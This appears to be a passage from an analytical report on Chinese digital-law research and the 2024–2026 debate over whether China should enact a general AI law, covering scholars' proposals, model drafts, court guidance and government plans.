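The field's growth is easier to establish than its status. Sun searched CNKI's database on 8 March 2025 for law papers in CSSCI journals that matched at least one of 13 keywords.

| Year | Digital law papers | All law papers | Share |
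|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 787 | 8,875 | 8.9% |
| 2017 | 912 | 8,926 | 10.2% |
| 2018 | 1,063 | 7,920 | 13.4% |
| 2019 | 1,356 | 8,378 | 16.2% |
| 2020 | 1,429 | 8,453 | 16.9% |
| 2021 | 1,605 | 8,468 | 19.0% |
| 2022 | 1,924 | 8,526 | 22.6% |
| 2023 | 1,975 | 8,511 | 23.2% |
| 2024 | 1,935 | 8,285 | 23.4% |

Digital law partly displaced other subjects. The number of papers on those subjects fell by more than a fifth, from 8,088 in 2016 to 6,350 in 2024. Growth in digital law may also have levelled off. The number of digital law papers fell slightly in 2024, and their share of all papers rose only because the total fell faster.

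These figures cover more than research on AI. The search terms include artificial intelligence, algorithms, large models, robots, autonomous driving and deepfakes, but also digital law itself, big data, blockchain, the metaverse, platform liability, personal information and "network" (网络). The last is the broadest, since it is the usual Chinese word for anything online. An article on internet fraud or online defamation would count even if it never mentioned AI. The search can also miss relevant work, because "data" alone is not a search term. For example, the abstract and keywords of Xiong and He's article on data property contain none of the 13 terms. The table is therefore better evidence of a trend than of the field's exact size.

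The society's English edition devoted a larger share of its papers to digital law. Sun counts 11 of the 30 papers in its first five issues of 2024, or 37 percent, as directly related to the field. With so few papers, a single themed issue could change that figure considerably. Sun presents the edition as a way to bring Chinese work on digital law to foreign readers, so the editors may have chosen such papers partly for that reason.

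Sun is less impressed by the quality. Sun writes that many papers follow the same formula of taking a new technology, listing its risks and proposing a remedy for each. Authors often copy the risks from earlier papers on similar technology, and the remedies do not match the risks. Sun blames the pressure to publish, because such papers need little preparation, and journals that choose fashionable subjects to attract citations. The result is a great deal of repetition. Sun also complains that the field borrows its main ideas from the West, such as the American scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law" and the idea that the meaning carried by data has property value. The citation for the second is Sun's own article in *China Legal Science*.

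The practical advice is often weak too. Few legal scholars have technical training, and Sun suspects that some get their picture of technology from science fiction. Their work is judged by other academics, so they have little reason to find out whether a regulator or company could use it. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, a generally favourable survey, report that critics also accuse the field of creating "academic bubbles" by neglecting basic legal theory. Liu Yanhong made much the same complaint in 2019.

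Sun has an interest in the matter as deputy chief editor of 东方法学, a law journal of the Shanghai Law Society that publishes heavily on digital subjects and competes with *China Legal Science* for authors. Sun's criticism of journals is more credible because it applies to Sun's own profession, but the praise deserves more caution. Sun's example of editors usefully leading a debate is a 2024 issue of 东方法学, for which the journal commissioned young scholars to write about humanoid robots. That issue could equally be an example of research that follows each new technology, which Sun lists among the field's faults.

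## 2024 to 2026: whether China should pass one general AI law

China regulates AI mostly through separate rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. These rules come from ministries and agencies and rank below statutes. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the national legislature, and in March 2024 the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act. By then, Chinese legal scholars were debating whether China needed one general AI statute and what it should contain. *China Legal Science* published two articles on the subject in issue 5 of 2024, but much of the debate took place in other journals.

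### Lin Huanmin's two-part law

The EU's AI Act is the best-known example of risk-based regulation. It bans some uses of AI, places heavy duties on high-risk systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Lin Huanmin (2024), of the Central University of Finance and Economics, argues in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (The basic path of AI legislation) that China need not copy this approach. According to the abstract, Lin objects that risks are hard to assess and classify, and that the approach lets harm happen. A general-purpose model is hard to classify, for example, because it may write advertisements for one customer and summarise medical records for another. The objection about harm is probably that a regulator who accepts a tolerable level of risk also accepts that some people will be hurt, and that a risk grade gives those people no claim of their own.

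Lin considers AI unusual because it is a specialised field of research that also changes how people do other things, from driving to lending. Lin therefore wants an AI law to cover both research and applications. It should respect scientists' autonomy, remove institutional barriers to research and make ethics part of development. It should also deal with what happens when AI changes the way an activity works.

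For applications, Lin relies on general rights and duties, including new rights. General rights are useful because their weight can vary with the setting. Speed may matter most in an emergency ward, for instance, and equal treatment in hiring. Lin also wants room for experiment through regulatory sandboxes and delegated rule-making. In a sandbox, firms test a product under supervision while some of the usual rules are relaxed. Delegated rule-making lets another body write rules that the national legislature is not ready to settle. Shenzhen, which has special legislative powers as an economic zone, has already passed China's first local law on self-driving cars.

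The scheme's main weakness is that it is unclear when research becomes use and the stricter half of the law begins to apply, since a company can train a model, try it on its own staff and sell it within a few months. Lin's approach also still requires some risk assessment, because somebody must decide which products need a sandbox and which can go straight to market.

The other article in the issue, *赋能型人工智能治理的理念确立与机制构建* (2024) by Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University, puts more weight on helping the industry. Zhang calls for "enabling" governance, whose first task is to build the capacity to develop AI safely. Zhang's proposals include "safe harbours", which protect companies from liability if they meet set conditions, and AI safety insurance.

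### A framework, small steps or a delay

Zhang Linghan (2024), of China University of Political Science and Law, also wants a statute. *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, published in the journal 法律科学, proposes a law of "general provisions" that would aim to promote development and put people first. The state would then add to its system of supervision in stages.

A collection of short essays from the same year, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), gives some reasons for this restraint. In it, Zheng Zhifeng advises lawmakers to leave gaps where there is no consensus, such as on property rights in data. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology prefers broad clauses because fields such as medicine and driving need their own rules. Cheng also reports that companies find it hard to tell where the assessment of large models ends and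 ethics review begins.

Zhou Hanhua, who also opposed new property rights in data, favours changing existing branches of law in small steps. In *论我国人工智能立法的定位*, published in 现代法学, Zhou (2024) criticises part of China's approach for treating AI as a matter of managing online content. In Marxist terms, Zhou says, this puts a productive force under rules meant for the "superstructure" (roughly, politics and ideas). Zhou would both repeal rules that hold AI back and add new ones, and fears that a single uniform law could do damage that is hard to undo.

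Mei Xiaying, of the University of International Business and Economics, thinks it is too early for a unified law. In *人工智能立法的基本问题*, published in 法学家, Mei (2025) argues that law responds to technology late and only to a limited extent, and that a unified statute needs something new and systematic to regulate. Mei suggests deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between people and machines as candidates, but legal theory has not yet worked out either.

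The disagreement is partly about timing. Zhou's fear of an irreversible mistake applies more to a detailed code than to Zhang Linghan's framework, which leaves most of the detail for later. But a framework risks being too vague. In Chen Lei's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview article in Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences warns that a law that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles. Zhi wants rules for separate fields first and a unified law once lawmakers understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules well enough. Because AI keeps changing, this could delay the law for a long time.

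Waiting also has a drawback, because people already bring disputes about AI to court. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on such cases. Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, a commentary for the Beijing News, defends the court for filling a gap, since judges cannot refuse a case just because no statute covers it. The guidance ties liability to a party's control over the risk. A company that provides an AI model need not screen every output in advance, but must act once a rights holder notifies it of an infringement.

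### The scholars' drafts

Some academics went further and wrote model statutes, which have no legal force. Two were circulating by May 2024, and Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan describe them in the 2024 collection.

| | Model AI Law 2.0 | Seven-university draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | China University of Political Science and Law and six other universities |
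| Strictest controls | A licence for activities on a "negative list" | Extra duties for "critical AI", such as systems in critical infrastructure, systems with major effects on life, liberty or dignity, and the most capable foundation models |
| Other AI | Providers register once they have enough users | Lighter duties |
| Free, open-source AI | Reduced or no liability under certain conditions | Exempt |
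| Distinctive features | One national AI authority; tax relief for spending on safety | A chapter on individual rights; provisions for nine particular uses |

Zhou Hui's group chose a negative list because vague risk grades would make it hard for companies to plan and raise their costs. A list is easier to follow, but officials must still decide what belongs on it. Lin's objection about classifying risks therefore applies to this draft too, though less strongly, because officials choose between only two categories.

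Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published another draft in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the draft covers questions such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission and how victims of face-swapped videos can collect evidence. Scholars told the magazine that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. The China Law Society did not issue any of the three drafts.

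### Software that screens job applicants

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. The supplier trained it on the retailer's past hiring decisions, and it gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment. Scoring this way looks neutral but counts against many mothers. One of them applies and is not offered an interview.

Under risk-based regulation, most of the supplier's duties apply before she applies for the job. The EU's Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so the supplier must manage its risks, check the training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These measures could find the problem before it affects anyone, but Wang Tianfan (2024), in *人工智能监管的路径选择*, counts higher costs for companies among the Act's difficulties. The protection also depends on how the law classifies the software. Hiring is not one of the nine uses in the seven-university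 draft, and it is debatable whether losing a job opportunity affects a person's dignity enough to make the software "critical AI".

Lin's dual model would regulate the software's development and use differently. During development, the law would give the supplier considerable freedom but expect its engineers to consider fairness, for example by comparing scores for men and women. Once the retailer uses the software, applicants would have rights against the retailer, perhaps including a right to have a person review the result. A city could also run a sandbox in which several employers try the software and a regulator compares the software's choices with those of human recruiters. Outside a sandbox, much would depend on rejected applicants using their rights, although each, like a refused borrower, would see only their own case.

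For hiring, sector rules start from the Employment Promotion Law, which already bans discrimination on grounds such as sex and ethnicity and lets applicants sue. The Personal Information Protection Law adds a right to an explanation. Ding Xiaodong (2024), in *人工智能风险的法律规制*, would apply risk regulation to those who use AI or build it into products, and leave AI providers mainly to regulate themselves. For private companies, Ding also relies on liability after harm occurs. A retailer that buys hiring software would therefore answer for its hiring, although it may know little about how the software works. If the supplier sells the same product to a hundred employers, each might have to discover the same fault separately.

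The applicant's main difficulty would be proof, though the Supreme People's Court's guidance may help. If a party refuses without good reason to produce electronic evidence it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence is unfavourable to the party withholding it. But this helps only once she has sued, so the most useful duty is probably to test the software on many applicants before and during its use. Either a general AI law or an amendment to employment law could impose that duty.

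### Severe risks and loss of control

Regulators roughly understand the serious harm that hiring software can do, but they know much less about how people might lose control of a very capable system. The abstracts of the two articles in *China Legal Science* do not mention loss of control. Zhang Jiyu's safety insurance could compensate for a crash or a faulty diagnosis, but insurers could hardly cover a catastrophe.

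Some of the 2024 writing was too relaxed about new dangers. In the collection of essays, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue suggested that the risks of generative AI had settled into familiar types and had not gone far beyond what legislators had imagined. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, Zhong Yiming's October 2026 report for the Procuratorate Daily, opened with OpenAI's decision that August to slow the expansion of its models because of rising risk.

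Mei addresses control most directly, dismissing AI's "self-awareness" as an illusion and arguing that humans should remain in charge. In Mei's view, the law should not treat machines as people and should give priority to humans and to safety. Mei concludes from these principles that rules on alignment are needed, so that AI systems act as people intend. But Mei also thinks that current ideas of transparency and accountability are incoherent until researchers can see inside the "black box". If so, lawmakers can require human control before anyone knows how to verify it.

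Chen Bin (2026), in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, reports that Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, wants rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The rules would cover how agents identify themselves, what they may do, what records they keep and how people control them. Li also called for faster work on a basic AI law.

Others distrust legislation motivated by fear of AI. The essay *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, objects to drafting a law from a list of risks ranging from biased algorithms to machines that dominate humanity. It traces many of these risks to a mismatch between a system's capability and its intelligence, and asks lawmakers to fit both to the task. This is useful for thinking about agents, since a system that can do a great deal but has poor judgment is dangerous in almost any setting.

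Severe risks are the strongest reason for some general rules. A model that escapes its developer's control belongs to no particular sector, and even Ding would regulate AI providers directly on national security and major public safety. In the 2024 collection, Han Xuzhi would exempt pure research, free open-source provision, personal use and military use from a general law. The research exemption is meant to spare university laboratories, but a dangerous model could cause harm before its developer offers it to anyone.

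### What the government has announced

The State Council and the legislature's Standing Committee both published their plans for the year on 11 May 2026. In its plan, as quoted in Chen Lei's article, the State Council promises to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI. It also promises laws on shared needs such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses. The Standing Committee is more cautious. It tells the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting but sets no date for considering a bill.

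The clearest later statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and on rules for data, computing power, algorithms and key uses. Caixin noted that China still had no national statute dedicated to AI. On 6 November the Standing Committee voted to ratify an agreement on setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

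*国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, has a headline announcing faster work on the "AI Law", but the officials in the article talk about monitoring risks, preparing for emergencies and keeping AI under human direction, and do not mention such a law. In a Beijing News headline (2026), the justice ministry official Yang Xiangbin calls for progress on "AI-related legislation", which could mean one statute or several.

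Meanwhile, the step-by-step approach continues. In August 2026 the Standing Committee considered a revision of the road traffic safety law that would add a system for self-driving cars, according to People's Daily (2026). The government is therefore pursuing both approaches. This is closest to Zhang Linghan's framework, with detailed rules elsewhere, and doesn't require choosing between Zhang and Zhou Hanhua.

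### Did the journals influence lawmakers?

Officials had shown an interest in the subject before either article in *China Legal Science* came out, which suggests that they set the topic. The State Council had put an AI law on its agenda more than a year before Lin's article appeared. State research funds also supported both articles. Lin had a grant from the National Social Science Fund, and Zhang Jiyu had support from the science and education ministries. Officials may still have used the results.

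Scholars also adopted some phrases from officials. Zhang Linghan's essay in the 2024 collection uses the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and cites a newspaper report of a 2023 meeting between Premier Li Qiang and German business leaders. Shen Weixing, whose work on data rights appeared in *China Legal Science*, repeated the slogan on television when explaining the Supreme People's Court's guidance in 2026.

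Shen's appearance in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) is the best sign of a connection between the journal's authors and official rule-making. Shen says the biggest argument during drafting was over whether the rules would hold back technology and industry, which suggests that Shen took part in the drafting or was close to those who did. It does not show that the drafters used Shen's article, which dealt with data rights, not liability for AI.

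A proposal's similarity to a later court rule is also weak evidence of influence. Zhang Jiyu recommended safe harbours in 2024, and the court adopted one in 2026. But Cheng Ying had proposed a notice-based safe harbour several months before Zhang's article, and internet law had long used the idea. The court also protects developers who offer code free and openly and explain its functions and risks. Contributors to the 2024 collection had suggested much the same, but it was published in a Beihang University journal, so the society cannot claim credit for their suggestion.

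Legislative plans list bills and seldom give reasons for them, so it means little that the passages Legal Daily quotes from the 2026 plans cite no scholarship. The explanation that officials present with a bill, such as the one the justice minister, He Rong, gave for the traffic law revision, would be more useful, though even that might not name a journal article. Records of whom the drafters consulted, or a comparison of successive drafts, would be better evidence of whether a scholar's proposal had changed the text.
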